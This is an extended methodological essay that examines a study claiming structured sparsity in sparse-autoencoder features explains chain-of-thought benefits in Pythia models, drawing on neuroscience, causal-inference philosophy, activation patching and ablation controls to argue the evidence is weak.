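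The finding concerns how much training has to change a model. Even the smallest LoRA update can alter every entry in a weight matrix, and it may leave the hidden states sparser, denser or just as sparse as before. Prasad and colleagues did not measure the hidden states.

### What denser codes can do

Extreme sparsity limits how many things a network can represent. Twenty neurons can represent only 20 different things if exactly one is active at a time, but 184,756 if exactly ten are. The review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* makes this point about the brain region that flies use to learn smells. With about 2,000 cells and one active cell per smell, a fly could represent at most about 2,000 smells, and would miss a smell whenever its cell failed to respond. Moderate sparsity is much less limiting, because there are an enormous number of ways to choose 200 active neurons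 from 10,240.

Neuroscientists have also studied mixed selectivity, in which neurons respond to combinations of properties. According to the review *Neural population coding*, nonlinear mixing gives neural activity more dimensions and lets later brain areas extract information by taking weighted sums. For example, no weighted sum of two bits *x* and *y* gives their parity, but if we add a neuron *z* that is active only when both bits are 1, the parity is *x* + *y* − 2*z*. This neuron is active for only one of the four possible inputs, so mixed codes can also be sparse, and evidence for mixing isn't necessarily evidence for dense codes.

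Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied how active mixed selectivity neurons should be. They found that their sparseness controls the balance between discrimination and generalisation. A network has to respond differently to similar inputs that need different responses (discrimination) and consistently to noisy versions of the same input (generalisation).

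Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023) showed in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* that the best level of sparsity depends on the task. In their model of the cerebellum, a large layer of neurons feeds a trained output, and a threshold sets the fraction of neurons that are active. When the model had to sort random patterns into arbitrary categories, it did best with fewer than 10% active, because sparser activity separates similar inputs more. When the output had to vary smoothly with the input, much denser activity was best, particularly with few training examples. Similar inputs then activated many of the same neurons, so what the model learned about one carried over to others.

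Multi-step arithmetic seems to involve both kinds of task. Choosing whether to add or subtract means sorting problems into categories, while subtraction itself gives similar results for similar inputs, such as 37 − 20 and 36 − 20. We can't tell from a cerebellum model with one trained layer which kind of task matters more in a transformer, but the model's results undermine any general claim that sparser is better. Familiarity may also matter, since *Farther the Shift* found denser representations for more familiar inputs.

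### Searching several paths at once

A dense state might also help a model represent several possibilities at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied continuous chains of thought, in which the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The task was to decide which of two points in a network of one-way links can be reached from a starting point.

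They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve this by exploring all the routes at once. After *c* steps, its hidden state is an equal mixture of the vectors for every point within *c* links of the start. The first layer records the two ends of each link. The second attends to links that start from any point in the current mixture and adds the points they lead to. A feedforward block then filters out weak signals and evens up the rest. At the end, the model picks the candidate that is stronger in the mixture. The number of steps is at most the number of links on the shortest route between the two points that are farthest apart. With a written chain, the steps needed by the best known method grow with the square of the number of points, although nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

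Zhu and colleagues also trained such a model on problems with three or four links to follow. It solved almost all of them, while a two-layer model with a written chain solved about 75% and a 12-layer one 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The model's hidden states resembled the proof's mixture, with more weight on points at the edge of the search and most on the correct route, even though the training examples showed only the correct route. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, attributes this mixture to a limit on how strongly the model comes to favour any one link during training.

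"Superposition" here means that several options are active at once, not that features outnumber dimensions. The difference matters because the proof avoids interference by giving every point a direction at right angles to all the others. If the directions overlapped, interference would return. An equal mixture of 200 points in 2,560 dimensions would give each point a signal of about 0.07 and interference of about 0.02, the same interference-to-signal ratio of 0.28 as before. The result also applies less directly to written chains, in which the model must choose one token at each step.

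### Where the two cases disagree

If interference limits reasoning, activating irrelevant features should make a model less accurate even when the relevant features keep their values. This loss of accuracy should be greater in longer chains of reasoning and smaller in wider models. Suppressing irrelevant features should improve accuracy.

If models benefit from denser states, suppressing the weaker features should make reasoning worse, because some of them represent alternatives the model may still need. The harm should be greatest on problems with many possible routes and small on problems like the one about the rolls, where each step leads to only one next step. Sparser activity should also make it harder to extend a smooth rule to new numbers, but do less damage to arbitrary distinctions the model has already learned.

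Both effects could operate in the same model. The model would then perform best with an intermediate number of active features, and that number would differ between tasks and perhaps between steps. In a search, for instance, the best number might rise while the model explores and fall once it settles on a route. Two equally good chains of reasoning could therefore have different average sparsity.

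## What would show that sparsity is a cause and not an accompaniment?

Observing that accuracy rises with sparsity doesn't test the arguments for sparse or dense states, because both lead to predictions about what happens when someone changes the number of active features. On the interventionist account of causation, *X* causes *Y* if *Y* changes when someone changes *X* without changing anything else that affects *Y* by another route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the versions of this account developed by Judea Pearl and James Woodward.

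Pearl writes do(*X* = *x*) for setting *X* to the value *x*. For sparsity, the causal question is whether P(correct | do(sparsity = *s*)) varies with *s*. An observational study instead estimates P(correct | sparsity = *s*), the share of right answers among runs that happened to have that sparsity. The two can differ. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, point out that if unmeasured factors may be involved, a linear correlation of any size is compatible with a causal effect of any size, including none.

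### Four ways to get the same correlation

Suppose that, across many word problems, a model's hidden states are sparser when it answers correctly. At least four causal structures would produce this pattern.

| Structure | How it could arise in the problem about the rolls | A test that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity improves reasoning | With few other features active, the next block reads "36" more reliably | Change sparsity and leave the relevant features alone |
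| Reasoning produces sparsity | Once the model has found 36, it can drop the features for 3 and 12 | Measure sparsity before the model has found 36 |
| An outside factor produces both | A longer prompt makes the problem easier and also changes the activity | Compare prompts of equal length and familiarity |
| Sparsity is a by-product of the features that do the work | A strong feature for 36 leads to the right answer and also holds more of the energy | Change the strength of that feature, then change sparsity without it |

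The by-product explanation is the hardest of these to rule out. If ten features lie along separate axes, nine with strength 1 and the feature for 36 with strength 3, the largest coordinate holds 9/18 of the energy, or 50%. Raising that feature's strength to 5 increases its share to 25/34, or 74%, without weakening any other feature. Matching the prompts for length and familiarity wouldn't rule out this explanation, because the feature's strength can still vary between problems.

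Several of these structures can operate at once, and their effects can cancel out. *Farther the Shift* found that familiar inputs tend to have denser representations. Familiar inputs are presumably also easier, so right answers would tend to be associated with denser states, which could hide a real benefit of sparsity.

### What probes, ablation and patching can establish

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires two kinds of evidence to say that part of a network represents a concept. One is that the part is active when the concept is present, which is the only kind a probe supplies. The other is that removing or changing the part alters the concept's role in the prediction.

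As Barez and colleagues explain, a probe may detect information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe that is flexible enough may also compute the property from other information. To guard against this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. But even a probe that perfectly predicted right answers from sparsity would support only claim (1), that sparsity accompanies reasoning.

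Ablation tests whether a model needs certain components. If removing them lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of random components, that is good evidence that the model needs them. If accuracy doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence that they are unnecessary, because other components may take over. Suppressing more activity also needn't do more harm, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show for GPT-2 small in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads as mainly responsible for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Knocking out those 26 lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 points of the model's raw score, but knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help when the 26 are working but push towards the wrong name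 when they are not.

Patching can show that the information in a state is enough to change the answer, at least in that context. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), patching is most convincing when combined with ablation, tests on new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states.

Patching a single direction can also produce a larger effect than patching the whole change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a toy network that writes its input into a three-number state along (1, 0, 1) and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third. If the input rises by 1, the output rises by 1. Patching only the part of this change that lies along (1, 2, 2)/3 adds (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) to the state, and the output rises by 2. The partial patch has twice the effect of the complete one because it changes the second number, which affects the output but never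 varies with the input. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports similar effects in unmodified models on natural tasks when researchers train the patch to produce the change they are looking for.

### A probe followed by an intervention

The arithmetic study by Kudo and colleagues combines the two kinds of evidence. It uses problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 more that shared no sums with the first set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes recovered B in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9% before the chain of thought began, compared with 100% and 97.4% during it.

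They then ran the model on one problem and replaced some of its hidden states with those from another problem, one equation and four layers at a time. If the first problem's answer was 6 and the second's was 7, a patch counted as successful if the model answered 7. Patches within the chain often succeeded, while patches within the question had little effect.

The most informative case comes just before the model writes the value of B. At that point, patching the chain's restatement of the equation "B = 2 + 3" changed the value Qwen2.5-7B wrote, but patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect. The probes could recover B from the question's hidden states about half the time, so the information was present there, but the model made little use of it at that point. In some other model families, patching the question had a weak effect.

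The result holds for a chain that has already been written, because the preceding text stayed fixed during patching. The paper also acknowledges that hidden states carry mixed information, so a patch may transfer more than the intended number. Even a patch that transferred only that number would have tested claim (2), not claim (3), because the two problems had the same format and their hidden states were probably about equally sparse.

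### Sparsity is a summary of many components

A sparsity score reduces thousands of numbers to one, so changing the score means changing some of those numbers. Suppose four features are equally active at the end of the problem about the rolls: "the total is 36", "subtract 20", "baker" and "bread". There are six ways to keep two of them, all equally sparse. Only one keeps both of the features that lead to 16, and another keeps just "baker" and "bread". The effect of going from four active features to two therefore depends on which two remain.

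Medical researchers met this problem with total cholesterol, which adds together a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In an example with invented figures, Spirtes and Scheines compare two people with the same medium total. The one with high LDL and low HDL has an 80% risk of heart disease, while the one with low LDL and high HDL has a 10% risk. A diet that brings the total to medium could therefore do a lot of harm or a lot of good. A randomised trial of one diet would measure that diet's effect on heart disease, but it would not show that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol might have a very different effect on heart disease.

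In a variation on the example, both ways of reaching a medium total lead to a 30% risk. Total cholesterol then has a determinate effect on heart disease, even though it is still a sum of two things. Researchers could test whether sparsity has such an effect on accuracy by bringing a model to the same sparsity in several ways and checking whether its accuracy is the same each time.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) turns the idea into a definition. The exact firing times of all the neurons in a brain determine whether it has a 30 Hz rhythm, but many different sets of firing times can produce that rhythm. A summary like this counts as a cause if all the detailed states with the same summary value have the same effect. By this standard, sparsity can't be the cause of the answer "16", because equally sparse states can hold 36 or 48. It could still be a cause of accuracy across many problems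 if, among states that held the relevant facts at equal strength, those with fewer other active features were more often followed by right answers.

A second ambiguity is whether the experimenter or the model's input determines which components are removed. An experimenter could switch off the same 100 features in every run, or keep only the 50 strongest features in each run. The fixed list overrides the model's normal response to its input, while under the second rule the features kept still depend on the input. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) shows that the effect of an aggregate isn't well defined until a researcher specifies this too. One remedy, which *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) adopts, is to require a statement of how each high-level intervention works at the lower level, such as which diets count as lowering total cholesterol. For sparsity,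 that means reporting which features an experiment removes and by what rule.

Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several relevant variables at once. Interventions on a whole are always fat-handed with respect to its parts. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses this to explain why experiments on wholes and parts look like causal experiments, although a whole doesn't cause changes in its own parts. Likewise, sparsity consists in most coordinates being near zero, so it doesn't cause them to be near zero. Claim (3), that sparsity as such contributes to reasoning, therefore has to mean that the model's later computation depends on how many components are active, regardless of which ones.

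### Controls for an experiment on sparsity

The most direct test varies sparsity while keeping the content fixed. An experimenter could leave the features for "the total is 36" and "subtract 20" at their normal strengths and add 10, 50 or 200 features unrelated to the problem. To confirm that the content is unchanged, the experimenter should check those strengths rather than the accuracy of a probe. If interference is real, it will also make the features harder for a probe to read, which would be part of the effect under study.

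Rotating the residual stream comes close to such a test for sparsity along the stream's axes, because it can make the hidden states much denser without changing the model's answers. So good reasoning doesn't require activity to be concentrated on a few of those axes. But the rotation changes the weights and leaves the number of active features the same, so it doesn't show how a model with fixed weights would respond to more active features.

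The reverse test keeps sparsity fixed and varies the content. If deleting 50 features lowers accuracy by ten points, and replacing them with 50 unrelated features of the same strength also lowers it by ten points, the simplest explanation is that the model needed what the original 50 represented. If deletion lowers accuracy less than replacement does, having fewer active features may have partly compensated for the lost content.

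Removing coordinates shortens the state vector, so the experiment needs a control for length. For example, the state (3, 1, 1, 1) has length 3.46, and removing the three smaller coordinates reduces its length to 3. When the next block rescales the state to a standard length, the remaining coordinate ends up about 15% larger than it would have been. Any improvement might come from this amplification rather than from sparsity. A control run could increase that coordinate by 15% after the rescaling step and leave the others active. Restoring the original length also matters for later layers, because each block adds its update to the unscaled state, and a shorter state makes up a smaller share of the sum.

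Suppressing random features is a standard baseline for ablation, and it also helps test claim (3). If the number of active features matters, suppressing 50 irrelevant features chosen at random should help about as much as suppressing 50 irrelevant features picked by hand. If only suppressing the hand-picked features helps, their content is the likelier explanation. The random features need to match the hand-picked ones in strength as well as number, since removing a weak feature hardly changes the state.

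An experiment needs to measure accuracy at many levels of sparsity, giving a dose-response curve, because the best level may lie in the middle. If accuracy peaks at 80 active features, comparing 20 with 200 might show no difference. The experiment should also test levels above and below the model's usual one. If accuracy falls in both directions, the cause may be disruption from the intervention rather than the change in sparsity.

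Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions produce hidden states unlike any the model produces naturally. In their simplest example, natural states fill a disc, and combining the horizontal position of one state at the edge with the vertical position of another can give a point 1.41 times as far from the centre as any natural state. They also measured the shifts away from the natural distribution caused by three common methods, including SAE reconstruction. Such shifts are harmless if later layers ignore them, but misleading if they activate pathways that are normally dormant. Experiments on sparsity should therefore report how far the altered states lie from natural ones, and give the most weight to changes within the model's normal range.

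Finally, the effect has to be specific to reasoning. If making a model's representations denser lowers its accuracy on word problems and on recalling capital cities by the same amount, sparsity may matter for processing text in general, which wouldn't explain an advantage in reasoning.

### How much of the benefit could pass through sparsity?

Even if sparsity does affect accuracy, it might account for only a sliver of the benefit of CoT. Causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it takes, gives a formula for the share. Let *Y*(*t*, *s*) be the accuracy with prompt *t* and sparsity *s*, where *t* is 1 for a CoT prompt and 0 for a plain one, and let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the levels of sparsity that the two prompts normally produce. Then

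total effect = *Y*(1, *s*₁) − *Y*(0, *s*₀)

natural indirect effect = *Y*(1, *s*₁) − *Y*(1, *s*₀)

The natural indirect effect is the accuracy that a model with a chain of thought would lose if its activity were only as sparse as under a plain prompt. Suppose an experiment gave these (invented) accuracies:

| | Sparsity usual for plain prompts | Sparsity usual for CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 23% |
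| CoT prompt | 52% | 60% |

The total effect is 40 points and the natural indirect effect is 8, so a fifth of the benefit passes through sparsity. The pure indirect effect, measured by starting from the plain prompt and raising only the sparsity, is 3 points, or 7.5% of the total. The 5-point difference between the two indirect effects is an interaction, meaning that sparsity helps more in this example when there is a chain of thought.

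Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that activation patching measures one of these effects or the other, depending on which run receives the patch. The choice matters little when the two prompts are nearly the same. When they ranked attention heads by each effect, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task in which the prompts differ by one word. The correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the task with the two names, where they used prompts that differed more. A CoT run and a plain run differ far more than that, so researchers should estimate all four cells of the table and report the interaction.

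The top-right and bottom-left cells are difficult to fill in because they require setting sparsity to a level the prompt wouldn't normally produce. Patching in a whole hidden state from the plain run would be a mistake, because that state might lack the 36 as well as being denser, and the formula would then attribute the effect of the missing number to sparsity. The runs also have different lengths, and a plain run has no token corresponding to the "36" in the chain, so the researchers would have to decide which tokens to compare.

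### A model experiment from image networks

Researchers who study image recognition faced a similar question about class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond much more to one class of image than to others. Selective neurons are easy to interpret, and many researchers assumed they were useful. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that ablation couldn't settle the question. Removing a selective neuron shows what happens to a network that learned to rely on it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place.

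They changed the property itself during training. For each unit, they computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then trained networks to minimise

classification error − α × average selectivity

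A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it, so one setting controls selectivity across the network. Leavitt and Morcos stated in advance what each result of discouraging selectivity would mean. If accuracy rose, selectivity had been impairing performance. If accuracy fell, selectivity was necessary. If accuracy stayed the same, selectivity was irrelevant or a by-product.

In ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy returned to about its starting level when selectivity reached 0.12, and fell steadily below 0.10. In ResNet20, a smaller network trained on the CIFAR10 image collection, reducing selectivity by 60% had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by about 95% changed accuracy by only two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network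 tested. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered it, and the largest brought it down to about 25%.

Their checks are as useful an example as their main result. They trained 20 copies of each network from different random starting points. They checked whether selectivity had shifted from single units to combinations of units, and found that the most selective combinations had also become less selective. They also checked whether rewarding selectivity had lowered accuracy by making units inactive for most images. Most units were still active for at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already dropped, so sparse activity didn't explain the drop.

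The fall in accuracy from rewarding selectivity may not be specific to selectivity, because a large reward for any property competes with the goal of classifying images correctly. The rise in accuracy from discouraging selectivity is harder to explain this way, although mild penalties of many kinds can help a network generalise. Training some networks with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would address both concerns.

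To apply the design to claim (3), researchers would replace selectivity with a measure of sparsity and train language models at many values of α. Each model's representation of facts could then adapt to its level of sparsity during training, and its hidden states would be natural for that model. But training changes weights throughout the network, so the sparser and denser models would also differ in many other ways. Changing the activity of a finished model keeps the weights the same, but may produce hidden states unlike any the model has learned to use.

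## What did the study that proposed the hypothesis find?

Chen and colleagues ran the same problems with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. They moved sparse autoencoder features from one run to the other, and this patching is their evidence that features associated with chain-of-thought affect the answer. They also compared how sparse the activity was in the two runs, which is where the idea of structured sparsity comes from. They never set a model's sparsity to different levels.

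### The two prompts

The problems came from the training portion of GSM8K. The plain prompt contained only the question. The CoT prompt began with the same three example problems each time, with step-by-step solutions, followed by the question. For both prompts, Chen and colleagues recorded the final token's hidden state at layer 2. They chose an early layer because previous research had found SAE features easier to interpret there.

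At that token, the model has not yet written anything. In the problem about the rolls, it has read three solutions to other problems, but "3 × 12 = 36" is not yet in the text. Kudo and colleagues found that the models they studied had not worked out the answer by this point. The patching experiment therefore concerns how worked examples prepare a model to answer. The steps the model writes later, which are the usual explanation for why CoT helps, do not affect these hidden states.

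Layer 2 is a third of the way through Pythia-70M but only a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B, so a difference between them could reflect the layer's relative depth as well as the models' size.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each model and each prompt, with dictionaries 4 or 8 times as large as the hidden state. The larger model's SAEs had 10,240 or 20,480 features. GSM8K has about 7,400 training problems, according to *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), and each problem supplied one hidden state per prompt, so these SAEs had more features than training examples. They could have reconstructed their training data by using a separate feature for each problem, and such features would not represent anything general. Chen and colleagues do not report how well the SAEs reconstructed hidden states from problems outside the training data.

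### Swapping features between runs

To patch a plain run, they encoded the hidden states from both prompts as lists of feature strengths, *z*_plain and *z*_CoT. They then chose a set of features *S* and built a mixed list:

*z*_patch = *z*_CoT for the features in *S*, and *z*_plain for all the others

The decoder turned this list back into a hidden state, and the remaining layers of the model processed it as usual. The score was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

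Δ log *P* = log *P*_patched(answer) − log *P*_baseline(answer)

In the thesis, Chen also considers scoring each answer by how far it is from the correct number, but rejects this because a closer answer doesn't necessarily come from better reasoning.

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues patched the *K* features whose strengths differed most between the two runs, with *K* up to 128 in the 2025 release and 256 in the published version. As a control, they also patched *K* randomly chosen features. They tested up to 1,000 problems per condition and repeated the experiment in reverse, patching features from the plain run into the CoT run.

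Suppose a dictionary has only four features, with strengths (0, 2, 0, 1) in the plain run and (3, 2, 0, 0) in the CoT run. The first feature differs most, so patching one feature into the plain run gives (3, 2, 0, 1). The patched list has three active features, while each original list had two. So patching from a sparser run can make the result denser. Chen and colleagues do not report how many features were active after patching, so even a reliable gain would support only claim (2), about particular features, not claim (3), about sparsity itself.

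### What happened to the answers

In the larger model, patching two CoT features into the plain run raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5 with the smaller dictionary and more than 3.2 with the larger one. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the correct answer became roughly 12 and 25 times as likely, respectively. The gain shrank as the number of patched features grew. The small model did not benefit from CoT features. The table gives the approximate values that Chen and colleagues describe in the 2025 release.

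| Model | Dictionary ratio | CoT features into the plain run | Plain features into the CoT run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | Over +2.5 with two features, falling to +1.8 | Little change |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | Over +3.2 with two features, falling to +2.4 | Descriptions conflict |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | Falls to −8 | Falls slightly less steeply |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | Below zero throughout, lowest about −3 | +3 with two features, falling to +1 |

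In the second row, Chen and colleagues describe a rising curve and conclude that the patches made the CoT run worse. But on their measure, a rising curve means the correct answer became more likely.

The last row fits poorly with the paper's interpretation. In the small model, patching features from the plain run into the CoT run raised the log-probability by about 3. This is as large as the main result for Pythia-2.8B, which came from patching CoT features into the plain run. If a gain of this size showed that CoT features carry reasoning in the larger model, it would also show that plain-prompt features carry reasoning in the smaller one.

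The small model's results also varied widely around their averages. With 20 patched features, gains and losses were about equally common, and some were as large as 30. A gain of 30 is possible only if the answer started with a probability below about one in ten trillion, so some of the changes involve answers that the model would practically never have given.

Most surprisingly, random features often raised the log-probability in the larger model more than the features that differed most did. Chen and colleagues illustrate this by writing that the model's "confidence in generating correct answers improves from 1.2 to 4.3". They repeat these numbers in the abstract but don't explain what they measure. The numbers can't be log-probabilities, which are never above zero, but they might be average gains from the two ways of choosing features.

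### Did the swapped features cause the gain?

Patching swaps some features from the CoT run into the plain run, but it also replaces the plain run's hidden state with an SAE reconstruction, which always loses or distorts some information. A fair baseline would therefore pass the plain state through the same SAE without swapping any features.

Chen and colleagues do not state clearly whether their baseline did this. In the thesis, Chen describes the baseline as the log-probability "before patching" and computes the patched state from the decoder alone, without adding back what the SAE failed to reconstruct. This suggests that the baseline kept the original hidden state *h*_plain. If so, the reported gain is the sum of two effects:

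effect of reconstruction = log *P* with *D*(*z*_plain) − log *P* with *h*_plain

effect of the swap = log *P* with *D*(*z*_patch) − log *P* with *D*(*z*_plain)

The effect of reconstruction is the same however many features are patched. If it were large and positive, the gain would appear as soon as the first features were patched and would depend little on which ones they were. The results for the larger model look rather like this. The gain appears immediately and doesn't grow further, and random features do at least as well as selected ones. A reconstruction error would normally make a model's predictions worse, but it could make a very unlikely answer more likely by spreading the probability over more tokens.

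The results don't separate the effect of swapping features from the effect of reconstruction. With the smaller dictionary, patching plain features into the larger model's CoT run had little effect, so reconstruction seems to have been fairly harmless there. In the small model, the losses grew with the number of CoT features, so the swap itself had an effect, though a harmful one. Reporting the result with zero features swapped would separate the two effects with very little extra work.

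The formula also assumes that feature 1 in *z*_CoT and feature 1 in *z*_plain are the same feature. But Chen and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the two prompts, and nothing in the training makes their numbering agree. Feature 1 might represent subtraction in one SAE and a question mark in the other. Copying its strength from the first SAE to the second would then strengthen the question mark feature.

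Chen and colleagues could have avoided this by using one of the two SAEs to encode both hidden states. But that SAE would have had to encode a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on, and its reconstructions for that prompt would probably have been worse. They refer to "the SAE encoder" without specifying which encoder or decoder they used, so it is unclear whether the patches transferred the intended features.

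The description of the random control is also ambiguous. In the set-up, the random features come from the full dictionary, but in the results they are "CoT-activated features", which is a much smaller pool if the SAE is sparse. Suppose 100 of the 10,240 features are active in at least one of the two runs. Two features drawn from the full dictionary would both be inactive about 98% of the time, so swapping them would replace zeros with zeros and change nothing. A draw of 20 would miss all the active features about 82% of the time. If such draws raised the log-probability by several points, the reconstruction would be the most likely cause. If the random features were all active in the CoT run, the control is more informative, because every draw would transfer something.

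### How structured sparsity enters the argument

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity and found it sparser under the CoT prompt, especially in Pythia-2.8B. The SAE features for CoT generally involved fewer residual-stream coordinates, but in the larger model the number varied more from feature to feature.

The study acknowledged that it might seem paradoxical for the condition with the sparsest activity to also have this variation. It explained this by proposing that the larger model gives complex features more coordinates than simple ones. It suggested that this might separate features more cleanly and so reduce the effects of superposition.

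As further evidence of better-organised features, the study had GPT-3.5-turbo describe what activated each feature and then predict the feature's activity from that description. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and the scores were averaged over 50 features per condition. In the larger model, the average was 0.056 for CoT features and −0.013 for plain ones, a statistically significant difference. In the smaller model, the averages were 0.018 and 0.016. A few CoT features in the larger model scored around 0.6, but an average of 0.056 means that most descriptions were almost useless for predicting activity.

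The evidence for sparsity is mainly visual. Chen and colleagues plot the distributions for the two prompts but do not give an average sparsity for either. The thesis counts a coordinate as inactive if it falls below a threshold, and gives 0.00001 as an example. If the coordinates followed a bell curve with a typical size of 0.5, only about one in 60,000 would fall below that threshold, so measured sparsity would be close to zero for both prompts. The difference in the plots must therefore come from larger thresholds or from the overall shape of the distributions. Either way, the difference depends on the scale of the coordinates, so it could partly reflect smaller values under the CoT prompt.

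Prompt length could also contribute, since the measure covers every input token. Massive activations often occur at the first token, which is about 1.1% of a 90-token prompt but only 0.4% of a 256-token one. A longer prompt would then have a smaller share of very large values, even if each token's hidden state were just as concentrated. Chen does report that the plain prompt produced more high activations in the larger model.

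The comparison between models has a similar problem, because Chen and colleagues compare numbers of coordinates, apparently without adjusting for the larger model's wider hidden state. Suppose that in both models some features involve 1% of the coordinates and others 11%. The range would be about 5 to 56 coordinates in the small model and 26 to 282 in the large one. The variation would look five times as great in the larger model, even though the percentages are the same. The hypothesis that unevenness explains better reasoning rests on this variation, so the measure of variation needs to account for width.

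### What the success of random features suggests

Chen and colleagues use structured sparsity to explain why random features did so well. They propose that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Picking the features with the largest differences captures a few strong features but misses the moderately active ones, which a random sample is more likely to include.

This result fits a distributed code at least as well as a sparse one. If a few strong features held the useful information, choosing them should work better than choosing features at random. When random choices work better, that suggests either that the information is spread across many features or that the ranking picks the wrong ones. Both explanations are possible in a model with dense hidden states, so the same result could occur there.

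The explanation also fits poorly with how the gain changed as more features were patched. If many moderately active features each added something useful, patching 128 of them should help more than patching two. In Pythia-2.8B with the smaller dictionary, the gain fell from over 2.5 with two features to about 1.8 with 128. Perhaps the added features interfered with one another, or the patched state moved too far from anything the model normally produces. But in that case, random features might have had an advantage only because they disturb the model less.

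The ranking may be part of the problem, because it selects the features that differ most between two prompts containing the same question. A feature for "12 rolls" should be present in both, so it would tend to rank low. A feature that marks text following a series of worked examples would rank high, even if it had nothing to do with arithmetic.

### Differences between the prompts

The CoT prompt contains many more numbers than the plain one, as well as example questions with solutions. If a patched feature signals that a number should come soon, it will raise the probability of 16 in the problem about the rolls, but it may raise the probability of 18 by just as much.

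It would help to test whether patching favours the correct number over plausible wrong ones, and to try patching in CoT features from a different problem. If those features raise the log-probability of the answer equally well, CoT features carry information about the format, or about worked examples in general, but not about the solution to this problem. A better control for the sparsity comparison would be a prompt of the same length with three example questions whose answers contain no reasoning.

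The prompts' final tokens may differ too. The CoT prompt ends with "A:", while Chen and colleagues describe the plain prompt as only the current problem, so it may end with the question mark. Because a hidden state at layer 2 still depends heavily on its own token, some of the features that differ most could reflect the difference between a colon and a question mark.

The prompt may even have been too long for the experiment, in which Chen and colleagues set a maximum of 256 tokens. In *Efficient Contextual LLM Cascades through Budget-Constrained Policy Learning* (2024), GSM8K inputs for GPT-3.5 averaged about 90 tokens as plain text and about 770 with a simple CoT prompt. If the CoT prompt contained eight examples, a common number, each took about 85 tokens. Three examples would then take about 255 tokens and leave almost no room for the question.

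The consequences would depend on which end was cut. Keeping the last 256 tokens would remove part of the first example, which might not matter much. Keeping the first 256 would remove most or all of the question. Since a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, the final hidden state would then be nearly the same for every problem, and the CoT features could contain no information about the problem.

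Chen and colleagues write in the 2025 release that they avoided truncation by tokenizing the full problem statement, up to the 256-token limit. They may have used unusually short examples, but they do not give the length of the CoT prompt or say what happened to longer inputs, so it is unclear whether any were truncated.

### Limitations that the researchers acknowledge

In the published paper, Chen and colleagues list four limitations. They patched only the final token, so they could not trace how information moves through a chain of reasoning. Their descriptions of features came from another language model and might sound plausible without being accurate. They tested only small models. Finally, SAEs can miss information that is spread across many directions, and features that are easy to interpret don't always affect the output.

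Chen is more candid in the thesis about what the results imply, noting that all the interventions took place at layer 2 and tested only some of the features, which limits how far the causal claims generalise. Chen also writes that finding features associated with CoT, along with greater sparsity, does not imply that those features are involved in the reasoning, and that because of superposition, the number of neurons per feature "may not reflect true representational complexity". This last caveat calls into question a central assumption of the hypothesis, that the number of neurons per feature indicates how the model allocates its resources.

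### Two model sizes and very low accuracy

In the 2025 release, Chen and colleagues described the difference between the models as "a clear scale threshold". In the published abstract, they call it a clear contrast for these two scales. The later description is better because two models are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual change, or from a difference between these models that has little to do with size.

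Chen says the study used only small models because computing power was limited, but that limit would not have ruled out models between the two sizes tested. *Pythia* (2023) covers eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, including four between the two that Chen and colleagues used. Testing those four at a comparable depth would show whether the effect appears suddenly, grows steadily or comes and goes as models get larger.

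A more basic problem is that Pythia-2.8B can barely do the task. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists its accuracy on GSM8K as 1.06%, or about 14 correct answers on roughly 1,300 problems, for the same original release of the weights and with five examples in the prompt. Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025), in *EasyMath*, note that small models often score close to zero on GSM8K when they get no examples. Pythia-70M can therefore hardly do much worse than Pythia-2.8B, and the "superior performance" that structured sparsity might explain is about one percentage point on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy for either model.

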